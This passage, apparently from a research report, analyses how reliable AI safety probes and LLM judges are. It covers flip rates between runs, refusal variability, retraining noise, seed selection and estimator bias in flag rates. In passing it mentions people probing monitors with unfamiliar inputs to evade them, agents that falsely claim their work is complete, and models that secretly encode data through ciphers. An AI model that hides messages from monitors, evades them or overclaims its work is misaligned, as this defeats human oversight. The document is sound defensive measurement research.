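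Khatri recommends reporting agreement input by input alongside accuracy. The simplest measure is the share of inputs that get the same verdict in both runs, but it is misleading when flags are rare. Two unrelated monitors that each flag a random 1% of inputs agree on 98% of them, because both leave almost everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. In Khatri's data, kappa falls from 0.999 at the prompt to 0.941 at the 20th token. AUROC changes by at most 0.05 points, so the probe still ranks the examples about equally well.

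### What this means for safety probes

The results are strong evidence that arithmetic differences between runs don't explain a noisy metric when the probe is applied to the prompt and the task resembles these two. On 1,000 prompts, fewer than one verdict would typically change between runs. Noise in such a metric needs another explanation, such as a retrained probe or a re-estimated threshold.

Khatri expected safety probes to be more sensitive because they face harder inputs. The experiment didn't test this, but accuracy on generated tokens did move more for film reviews, the harder task, than for spam, by an average of 0.36 points compared with 0.20. Even an unchanged flip rate would matter more to a monitor that flags few inputs. If 0.076% of verdicts flipped at a flag rate of 1%, about one in 26 flagged inputs would lose its flag in the next run.

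The experiment has other limits. The batches were small for a commercial server, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the flip rates exclude variation from retraining. Khatri also had to discard the float16 runs of Gemma 3 4B, because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can store.

A team using a probe on generated text can save the text and pass it through the model again in a fixed set-up before scoring it. The same text then always gets the same score, although a new run may still produce different text.

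### Refusals that change from sample to sample

At temperatures above 0, the model draws each token at random, so its responses vary by design. In the experiment on refusals, Larsen used temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each. The four models produced 20 responses to each of the 876 prompts, or 70,080 in total. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the responses. The table gives the share of prompts that received more than one label across the five seeds:

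| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Khatri's, because five runs offer more chances of a disagreement than two. If a model refuses a prompt nine times out of ten, two responses differ 18% of the time, while five responses aren't all the same 41% of the time. The flip rates between two seeds would be very roughly half those in the table.

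Here, a prompt is borderline if its probability of refusal is intermediate, even if each response clearly refuses or complies. For example, one request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Copyright requests were the least stable group. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable.

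Where the threshold falls on the labels also affects how many prompts flip. Across all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one of the three labels. The share that flips between safe and unsafe is 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe and 11.4% if it counts as safe.

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. It labelled identical Qwen 2.5 responses inconsistently on nine prompts, which account for nine of that model's 81 flips. The judge may have caused more, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts. For Llama, the same check found one inconsistent prompt among 643. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

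### Whether the overall refusal rate moves as much

Larsen reports refusal rates for all seeds combined, so they don't show how much the rate varied between seeds. Suppose that for Llama at temperature 1, about 12% of the labels (105 prompts) change between two seeds. If the randomness in each response is independent of the others, most of these changes should cancel out. The net change would typically be roughly ten prompts, or 1.2 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the share of labels that changed.

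Studies that repeated whole evaluations found similar changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares ten pairs of greedy runs on 100 attack prompts each. Between 0 and 28 verdicts flipped in each pair, while the attack success rate changed by a median of 2 points and at most 7. If 28 verdicts flipped in random directions, the net change would typically be about 5 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that the gap between refusal rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts changed by 1 to 6 points when they repeated a condition.

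Shifts this small can still change a ranking. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two greedy runs of the same four saved models on 200 prompts. The models produced 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses in one run and ranked in a different order in the other. The judge gave stable labels when it regraded the saved responses, so most of the change probably came from differences in the generated text. At most one response in 100 was identical in both runs.

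Flips don't always balance, however. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, changed the batch conditions under greedy decoding. Across 15 models, 159 verdicts changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe responses. Such imbalances would be very unlikely if each flip were independent and equally likely to go either way. They suggest that the batch conditions slightly changed the probability of refusal, although repeated flips on the same prompts could exaggerate the imbalance.

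The net effect was small in either case. The 15-model test covered 127,224 records, some of them ordinary knowledge questions, and the net difference was 78 (159 minus 81). Automatic scoring also introduced errors. In Kadadekar's first test, 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch conditions, but a manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate flips, lowering the rate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misclassified.

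### How consistent judges are

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes part of the noise in its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models repeatedly chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. The share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these disagreements may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

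The remaining noise varies greatly between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, with the model version held constant. On one benchmark of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. Gemini's noise largely averaged out, and it ranked the same models highest in all ten runs. But the Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

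In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge fixed answers from two models to 500 prompts, and repeated the default set-up three times at temperature 0. The total score stayed within about one point on a 100-point scale, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with the clearest winners.

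Yorke also had the judge give verdicts without reasoning, which cut disagreement between repeated runs to 2–7%. But part of this drop came from a change in the judging standard. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% in one such set-up, and the total score fell by about four points.

A task with clearer labels can give much steadier verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded 774 agent reports that covered only part of the assigned work. It graded each report eight times, labelling it as admitting the gap, leaving it out or falsely claiming to be complete. All eight labels agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and the headline rates moved by less than one point when the researchers picked one of the eight labels at random. Most disagreements were about whether a report had left out the gap or made a false claim.

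Replacing the judge can change the total much more than rerunning it. In Larsen's experiment, two judges labelled the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87.0% of them refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.4%. Llama 3.1 70B alone labelled 2,520 responses refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku alone labelled 203, so few of the disagreements cancelled. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a pair of judges whose disagreements nearly cancelled on refusals, with 25 in one direction and 24 in the other. On unsafe compliance, the same pair's disagreements split 266 to 5, which raised the measured rate from 6.4% to 17.4%.

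A judge can be consistently wrong. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict on 99.5% of items in one benchmark, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that a judge can give stable scores while agreeing poorly with human raters.

### What deterministic inference removes

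Engineers can prevent rounding differences by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The serving program vLLM has a batch-invariant mode that does this. Kadadekar tested it on 55 cases in which a label had changed in earlier runs. In the standard mode, 22 labels changed again, while in the batch-invariant mode none did and every response was identical word for word.

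vLLM's batch-invariant mode doesn't work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's logits matched to the last bit across different batches. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's default mode matched in 177 of 296 comparisons and its batch-invariant mode matched in all of them. With Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode matched in only 193 or 242, depending on which attention code it used. Their own engine, also called Vosti, matched in every test on seven models.

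Making output deterministic slows generation. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than vLLM's default mode. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower code, and throughput fell by 56%.

Even perfect determinism removes only the noise from rounding. At temperature 1, a fixed seed makes a response reproducible, but another seed may still turn a refusal into compliance. A team that uses a judge through a company's API usually can't control how the company's servers batch its requests. If a prompt is borderline because tokens are nearly tied, a deterministic set-up returns the same response every time, without showing that a slightly different set-up would have returned another. Khan and R made their model process the same number of token positions in every pass. Its responses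 to all 100 prompts were then the same with or without guessed tokens to speed it up, but 66 differed from those it gave when it processed one token at a time.

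## Retraining the probe

When a fixed probe is rerun, the flips mostly cancel. Retraining gives the probe new weights that apply to every input, so the scores are more likely to move together. Here, a run means training the probe once and testing it on the same inputs as in every other run. If retraining shifts the scores together, a larger test set won't remove the resulting noise.

### How new weights move the scores

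For a linear probe, the value before the logistic function is θ·a + b, where a is the text's average activation vector. Suppose retraining changes the weights by Δ and the constant by β. The value for input i then changes by

Δ·aᵢ + β = (Δ·ā + β) + Δ·(aᵢ − ā)

where ā is the average of a over all inputs. The bracket Δ·ā + β is the same for every input, so it is a shared shift. The remainder, Δ·(aᵢ − ā), differs between inputs and averages to zero over the test set. It still isn't independent noise, because inputs with similar activations move by similar amounts.

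When retraining changes scores only slightly, the flag rate changes by roughly f(t), the density of scores at the threshold, times the average change in score among inputs there. If those inputs are varied, their score changes may largely cancel, and the effect of retraining looks like independent noise. But if many of them share a topic or a jailbreak template, a change in the probe's weights for that feature can move them all across the threshold in the same direction.

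The size of Δ depends on the kind of probe. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every seed produces nearly the same probe if the training data stay the same and training runs to completion. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on images, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points. A linear probe can still change if the team retrains it on different examples. Neural networks, including probes with hidden layers, have many solutions of similar quality, and different seeds can reach different ones.

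### Jordan's 240,000 image classifiers

The most thorough study of this question comes from image recognition. In 2023, Jordan trained a small neural network 60,000 times at each of four durations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training images, so the networks in the first row are untrained:

| Epochs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
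|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

Even after 64 epochs, some seeds looked clearly better than others. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but a few networks exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

Most of this advantage came from the particular 10,000 test images. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If those results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

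The small excess over 0.145 implies that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The variance is about one-twentieth of that on the test set. Jordan also split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points above the mean on the other.

For classifiers with two classes, Jordan derived the size of the independent noise from a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of retrained networks put an image in a class, the image belongs to that class about 30% of the time. For an image that a share q of networks call positive, the variance between runs is q(1−q). Under calibration, the average error rate on such images is 2q(1−q): the image is positive with probability q and a network then misses it with probability 1−q, or the reverse. The variance is therefore half the error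 rate, which gives

variance of accuracy from independent flips ≈ error rate/(2n)

The formula predicted the variance well across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. Under the same assumption, two retrained classifiers disagree on a share of inputs equal to their error rate. A calibrated monitor with a 5% error rate would change about 50 of its verdicts on 1,000 inputs when retrained, while its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A monitor with a strict threshold probably doesn't satisfy the assumption, because among the inputs that only 30% of its retrained versions flag, much more than 30% may be harmful.

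Fixing the random seed makes one result reproducible, but any small change to the training set-up can still have the same effect as a new seed. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else unchanged. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained with different seeds.

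### Short training and unfamiliar inputs

The near-independence disappeared when training was short. After four epochs, the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited set of images was 0.52 points, almost as large as the 0.56 measured on the test set. The networks differed in quality, so testing them on more images wouldn't have narrowed the gap between them.

Unstable training had the same effect. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Across runs, the smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the actual test set and an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited one. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08.

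The case most relevant to monitors is a change in the inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and tested the same networks on five image collections. The last three differ deliberately from the training images:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited images (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
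| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Jordan left the cause open but pointed to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry. They found that inputs outside the range of the training data can make the result depend more on the random starting weights.

Plain gradient descent updates a linear probe's weights by adding combinations of the training examples' activations. If no training example has any activation along some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. This has no effect on inputs like the training data. But if a group of new inputs shares an activation in that direction, the leftover weights shift all their scores by a similar amount, which differs from seed to seed. A probe with 4,096 weights and 3,000 training examples has at least 1,096 such directions. Starting all weights at zero, or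 penalising large weights, reduces this variation but doesn't supply the missing information about how the probe should score the new inputs.

Many monitors run on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short prompts, and tested them on jailbreaks and on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. People who try to evade a monitor also look for such inputs. Retraining could therefore cause a larger shared shift when a monitor is in use than on a familiar test set, although we can't infer its size for a probe from results on image classifiers.

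Jordan's accuracy figures could also understate how much flag rates vary. When all scores rise, a monitor makes more errors on harmless inputs and fewer on harmful ones, and these changes partly cancel in overall accuracy. A team can avoid this by applying Jordan's estimator to harmless inputs alone. Every flag is then an error, so the estimate gives the variance of the false positive rate (FPR) that would remain on an unlimited test set.

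### Safety detectors trained with three seeds

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects harmful responses. A small recurrent neural network reads the language model's activations token by token, along with features of recurring activation patterns the team had already identified. The team trained each detector with three seeds and kept the threshold at 0.5. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for scores on completed responses from two models, using two datasets of labelled responses. F1 combines the true positive rate (TPR) with the share of flags that are correct.

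| Model and dataset | AUROC | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, WildGuard | 0.9753 ± 0.0009 | 0.838 ± 0.004 | 3.5% ± 1.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B, S-Eval | 0.9837 ± 0.0008 | 0.930 ± 0.011 | 6.1% ± 2.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 0.9738 ± 0.0016 | 0.791 ± 0.005 | 3.7% ± 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, S-Eval | 0.9947 ± 0.0003 | 0.958 ± 0.008 | 2.7% ± 0.2 points |

The spreads can be compared fairly as fractions of the errors they describe. For Qwen on WildGuard, AUROC is 0.0247 below 1, and its standard deviation of 0.0009 is about 4% of that gap. For the FPR, the standard deviation is 36% of the mean.

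The main results come from a seed with an FPR of 5.0% on WildGuard. The mean of the three seeds is 3.5%, so the other two average about 2.8%. On S-Eval, the published seed has an FPR of 8.8% and the other two average 4.7%. A reader of the main results would therefore expect nearly twice as many false alarms as the other two seeds produce on average.

Three seeds are enough to show that independent flips don't explain the result for Qwen on WildGuard. The test set has 1,441 safe responses, and the mean FPR is 3.5%. Independent flips would produce the most variance if every response had the same 3.5% chance of being flagged. Even then, the standard deviation would be √(0.035 × 0.965/1,441), or 0.49 points, compared with the 1.27 observed. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a spread this large would occur in only about one in 900 sets of three seeds. This row is one of the most striking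 in a longer table, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but independent flips are still a poor explanation.

The size of the spread is much less certain. With three normally distributed values, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, or from 0.7 to 8 points here. Three seeds are also too few to show that the Llama detector is steadier. If the two detectors were equally noisy, their standard deviations on WildGuard would still differ by a factor of three or more about 20% of the time. When Llama's detector scores responses during generation instead of at the end, its FPR on WildGuard has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as large as Qwen's.

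The experiment also can't separate the effect of the random seed from that of the training data, because seeds 43 and 44 changed both the training/validation split and the randomness in training. All three seeds shared the same activation patterns and training settings, so retraining the whole system could produce more variation.

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier results for a simpler probe, a logistic regression trained to detect when a model is secretly encoding sensitive data, for example as a cipher or as the first letters of successive lines. The team trained the probe on eight encoding methods and tested it on a ninth, rotating until each had been held out. Across three seeds, the average AUROC ranged from 0.9958 to 0.9980 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.9675 to 0.9805 for Mistral 7B.

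The weight vectors from different seeds had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so the angle between them was under 4 degrees. If activations vary equally in all directions, two such probes' values before the logistic function differ by about 6% of their standard deviation. We would expect this agreement from penalised logistic regression. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the weight vectors and the constant b, and a change in b shifts every score. The similarity is therefore evidence that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show that the flag rate is equally stable.

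### Why the ranking can stay stable while the flag rate moves

A uniform shift moves the FPR and TPR but leaves AUROC unchanged, and a simple model shows that this is enough to reproduce the pattern in the TRACE results. Suppose that harmless and harmful responses both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.975. Start with an FPR of 2.8%, then raise all scores by 0.27 standard deviations. For the 1,441 safe and 284 harmful responses in the Qwen WildGuard test set, the result is:

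| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| TPR | 81% | 87% |
| FPR | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| False alarms | 40 | 72 |

F1 hardly changes either, because catching more harmful responses nearly offsets the extra false alarms. The measured F1 was also stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A researcher comparing seeds by AUROC and F1 would therefore see almost no sign of the 80% increase in false alarms that an operator would face.

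The training procedure in *TRACE* allows such shifts. Garg and colleagues saved the version of each detector with the best average precision on validation data. Average precision, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so two versions with the same ranking would count as equally good even if one flagged twice as many safe responses at 0.5. The training loss penalises scores that are too high or too low overall, but this selection step does not.

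The cause could be a shared shift or any other change that preserves the order of the scores, such as stretching the scale, because all of these leave AUROC unchanged. If retraining scales up the probe's weights and constant by the same factor, scores above 0.5 move towards 1 and scores below it move towards 0. The flag rate then stays the same at a threshold of 0.5 but rises at 0.9.

AUROC can also miss changes in order near a strict threshold, because it averages over all pairs. Suppose 2% of harmless inputs move from just below the threshold to just above it, and only 5% of harmful inputs score within that narrow band. The FPR rises by 2 percentage points, but AUROC falls by at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. A small standard deviation in AUROC could therefore accompany either a shared shift or some local reordering. Counting the flips in each direction can help distinguish them, since a pure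 shift makes all flips go the same way.

Resetting the threshold after each retraining cancels out a uniform shift in scores, but it doesn't undo local reordering, and the new threshold has its own error. Results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 therefore show how much retraining changes an uncorrected monitor, and a recalibrated one may change less.

A stable ranking on one test set is weak evidence about flag rates on another. The MIRAGE probe for the model Phi-3.5 had an AUROC of 1.000 for every encoding method and all three seeds. But it flagged 100% of a separate set of harmless tasks related to encoding, such as explaining how a code works.

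### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

If seeds produce different probes, a team might train many and keep the best. Kramár and colleagues did this with 100 seeds for each probe design, keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. Their loss is a weighted average of error rates at a threshold chosen on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The table gives the same weighted error on the test data for five of the ten designs:

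| Probe design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Attention over rolling windows | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 20-head attention, highest token value per head | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and a head is one such set of weights. "Median seed" means the seed with the median validation loss.

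Across all ten designs, choosing the seed lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points. Two very unstable designs account for most of the average. Changing the design mattered more. The median seed had an error of 2.7% with attention over rolling windows, compared with 6.4% for the averaged linear probe. The researchers recommend still training several seeds, but putting more effort into the design than into searching for a good seed.

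The two linear designs use the same kind of trained weights but pool the tokens differently. Averaging produced almost no difference between seeds, while taking the highest moving average produced a large difference. One likely reason is that the maximum in a very long prompt depends on the few most extreme tokens, so a small change in the weights can affect it more than it affects an average over the whole prompt.

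The right-hand column exaggerates what better selection could achieve. With 100 seeds, some will do well on a given test set by chance, so the best of them partly reflects the choice of test examples. The same problem affects selection on validation data. If a seed's true quality and the noise in measuring it are both roughly normal and independent, the share of its apparent advantage that carries over to new data is

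variance in true quality/(variance in true quality + variance of the measurement noise)

For Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, this share is about 86% after four epochs but only 5% after 64. It is 86% for the larger BERT model and 7% for the smaller. Picking the best seed would therefore improve the short-trained networks and the larger BERT. For the others, the chosen seed would mostly just fit the data used to choose it.

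A larger validation set reduces the noise, so more of a seed's apparent advantage carries over to new inputs. Suppose the true FPR averages 3% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On 500 harmless validation inputs, independent flips could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, and only 22% of the apparent advantage would carry over. With 10,000 inputs, 85% would.

More validation data doesn't help in choosing a seed if it is the wrong kind. The seeds did differ in quality on Jordan's unfamiliar images, but a network's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set explained less than 1% of the variation in its accuracy on any of the other collections. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, were more strongly related to each other, at 14%. Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different kinds of data for validation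 and testing, with no long prompts or jailbreaks in the validation set. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

Selecting a probe from 100 seeds also adds uncertainty to the published result, because another 100 seeds would lead to a different selected probe. Kramár and colleagues found that, for their probes, this usually mattered more than the limited size of the test set. A confidence interval that treats the selected probe as fixed doesn't include this uncertainty.

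Comparing seeds at one fixed threshold can also mislead. One seed may have the lowest FPR only because its probe scores all inputs lower, including harmful ones, and raising another seed's threshold would have the same effect without a search. To remove this false advantage, a team can set each seed's threshold to flag the same share of harmless validation inputs, and then compare how many harmful ones each seed catches.

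## Flag rates that change smoothly, bend or jump

Each setting of a probe's weights has a true flag rate R, the share of all inputs from a source that would score above the threshold. Training finds one setting, with some error, and that error carries over to R. Whether the error in R fades as the training set grows depends on how R changes with the weights. R can change smoothly, bend at some point, or jump.

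On a test set of n inputs, the measured rate always moves in steps, since each input that crosses the threshold changes it by 1/n. With 1,000 inputs a step is 0.1 percentage points, and with a million it is too small to notice. A jump in R itself stays the same size however many inputs the team tests.

### Smooth rates

Suppose the weights move a small distance ε in some direction, and this raises the score of input i by ε·vᵢ, where vᵢ can be negative. As with any small retraining, R changes by about f(t) times the average movement of the inputs at the threshold. If scores have a density there, R therefore has the slope

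f(t) × (average vᵢ among inputs at the threshold)

If an update moves clearly harmless inputs by 0.2 but boundary inputs by only 0.01, R changes by 0.01 × f(t).

If a linear probe's score is its value before the logistic function, then raising the constant b by ε raises every input's score by ε, so the flag rate's slope with respect to b is f(t). Raising one weight by ε changes each input's score by ε times the matching activation, so the slope with respect to that weight is f(t) times the average of that activation among inputs scoring at the threshold.

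A function with a slope at a point is nearly a straight line close to that point, and ordinary large-sample theory depends on this. If the weights of a probe trained on m examples have roughly normal errors that shrink as 1/√m, then R's error is also roughly normal and shrinks at the same rate. Jiang, Zhang and Cai (2008), in *Estimating the Confidence Interval for Prediction Errors of Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, proved a result of this kind for support vector machines, a family of classifiers whose simplest form is linear. Under mild conditions, their estimate of the error rate converges to the true value, and the estimate's error approaches a normal distribution.

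The noise can still be large. With f(t) = 1, a typical shared shift of 0.02 gives R a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If drawing a new training set of 1,000 examples causes shifts of that size, halving the noise takes 4,000 examples and reducing it to 0.1 points takes 400,000. A team with a few thousand labelled examples could easily think this noise is irreducible, although it shrinks with more examples exactly as the ordinary theory predicts.

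### Rates that bend

Suppose a company runs a monitor in two languages and reports the higher of the two false positive rates (FPRs). The higher rate can be written as

max(R₁, R₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/2 + |R₁ − R₂|/2

The first part is smooth, but the second has a corner where the two rates are equal, because the absolute value switches from falling to rising there. Laber, Lizotte and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic treatment regimes*, used the same split to study medical trials where the target was the average outcome if every patient received the better of two treatments.

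Suppose both true FPRs are 5% and the company tests 475 harmless inputs in each language. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 1 point, and the second part of the formula, half the distance between the two measured rates, averages 1/√π = 0.56 points. The company will therefore report 5.56% on average, although the true maximum is 5%. Each measured rate is unbiased, but the higher of the two tends to be an overestimate.

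Quadrupling the number of inputs halves both the standard error and the bias, so the bias remains 56% of the standard error. The bias also grows with the number of groups. If the company reports the highest rate among three groups with equal true rates, that figure is too high by 0.85 points on average. With ten groups, it is too high by 1.54 points.

The probe in this example never changes, so a metric can bend even without retraining. Another example is the amount by which a monitor exceeds its allowed FPR, recorded as zero when the monitor is within the limit. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) illustrates the problem with the same function, a sample mean replaced by zero when it is negative. For a monitor whose true FPR is exactly at the 1% limit, tested on 1,000 harmless inputs, the reported excess averages 0.13 percentage points, although the true excess is zero.

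A single group's flag rate can also bend if scores are denser just below the threshold than just above it. Suppose the density is 2 below the threshold and 0 above it. A shared shift with a standard deviation of 0.02 can then raise R but not lower it, and raises it by 1.6 points on average.

### Why no estimator removes the bias

A company can't reliably correct the bias by subtracting 0.56 points, because the bias depends on the gap between the true rates. The bias is 0.56 points if the gap is 0, but 0.20 points if the gap is 1 point. The measured gap has a standard error of 1.41 points, so the company usually can't tell these two cases apart.

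Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, proved that no cleverer method gets round this. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The data come from a smooth family of distributions. Small changes in the parameters change the probabilities of the data smoothly, and the data carry information about every parameter. Flags in two groups satisfy this if both true rates lie strictly between 0 and 1.
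2. The target has a one-sided derivative in every direction. If the parameters start at the point of interest and move a short way in the direction h = (h₁, h₂), the target changes at a definite rate. Where R₁ = R₂, the higher rate changes at the rate max(h₁, h₂).
3. This derivative, viewed as a function of the direction h, is not continuously differentiable. The function max(h₁, h₂) has a crease along the line h₁ = h₂, so it meets this premise.

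Under these premises, no estimator is regular or locally asymptotically unbiased. An estimator is regular if its centred large-sample distribution stays the same under changes of order 1/√n to the data's true distribution, which are too small for n observations to detect reliably. It is locally asymptotically unbiased if its error, multiplied by √n, has a limiting distribution with mean zero after every such change.

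The proof reduces the problem to a single draw Z from a normal distribution with an unknown mean h. For large samples near the point of interest, every estimator with a limiting distribution corresponds to some function T(Z) of this draw, possibly with extra randomness added. Its average weights T by a bell curve centred on h, so the average changes smoothly as h moves. An unbiased estimator would need an average equal to max(h₁, h₂), which bends sharply where h₁ = h₂, so no unbiased estimator exists. A regular estimator with a finite average error would have the same average error for every h. Subtracting that constant would make it unbiased, so it can't exist either.

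The theorem applies to any procedure that uses only the data, including multi-step corrections and resampling methods. It also means that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can't have its stated coverage at and around the bend. In the published version, Hirano and Porter (2012) extended the result to quantiles, showing that no estimator can fall below the truth with a chosen probability, such as one half, throughout the neighbourhood of a bend.

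A company might settle for making the bias very small. Doss and Sethuraman (1989) proved in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate* that if no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose bias tends to zero must have variance that tends to infinity. Hirano and Porter point out that this happens at every value of the parameters, including those far from the bend.

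A correction can also reduce the bias at the tie by increasing it elsewhere. Laber and colleagues analysed a method that shrinks the estimated gap between two means before adding half of it to their average. If the gap is smaller than about 1.7 of its standard errors, the recommended setting treats it as zero. The table applies that setting to the two languages, each with a standard error of 1 point:

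| True gap between the two rates (points) | Bias of the plain maximum (points) | Bias after shrinking the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.04 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.81 |

The correction almost eliminates the bias when the rates are equal, but when they differ by 2 points it makes the estimate 0.7 points too low. For a safety report this is the more harmful error, because it understates the worse of the two rates. Stronger shrinkage further reduces the bias when the rates are equal, but Laber and colleagues proved that it also lets the worst bias near equality grow without limit. The company can avoid this problem by publishing both rates, since each is an ordinary proportion.

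The theorem doesn't apply to smooth flag rates because they don't meet its third premise. If R₁ is clearly higher than R₂, a small change moves the maximum at the rate h₁, whatever happens to R₂, and h₁ has no crease. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) gives the general rule that the large-sample error of such an estimate is the directional derivative applied to the normal error of the underlying parameters. The resulting error is normal if the derivative is linear, but a crease in the derivative makes it non-normal and also makes the standard bootstrap fail.

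### Rates that jump

Now suppose that 10% of the inputs are identical. They form an atom, a share of inputs that all have exactly the same score, and a retrained probe flags either all of them or none. If their score under a probe trained on unlimited data would equal the threshold exactly, a probe trained on finite data puts them above or below it with roughly equal chance. The flag rate is then 10 points higher in about half of the runs, which gives a standard deviation of

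10 points × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points

More training data brings the atom's score closer to the threshold in every run, but it doesn't change the odds that the score lands above or below it. The standard deviation of the flag rate is therefore 5 points whether the probe is trained on a thousand examples or a billion. A larger test set doesn't help either, because the identical inputs still make up 10% of it.

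A jump is worse than a bend because the error in R doesn't shrink as data accumulate, whereas at a bend the bias and the standard error shrink together. Hirano and Porter's theorem doesn't cover jumps. When the parameters move a distance ε across a jump, R changes by 10 points however small ε is, so the change divided by ε grows without limit as ε shrinks. R therefore has no finite one-sided derivative in that direction, and the theorem's second premise fails.

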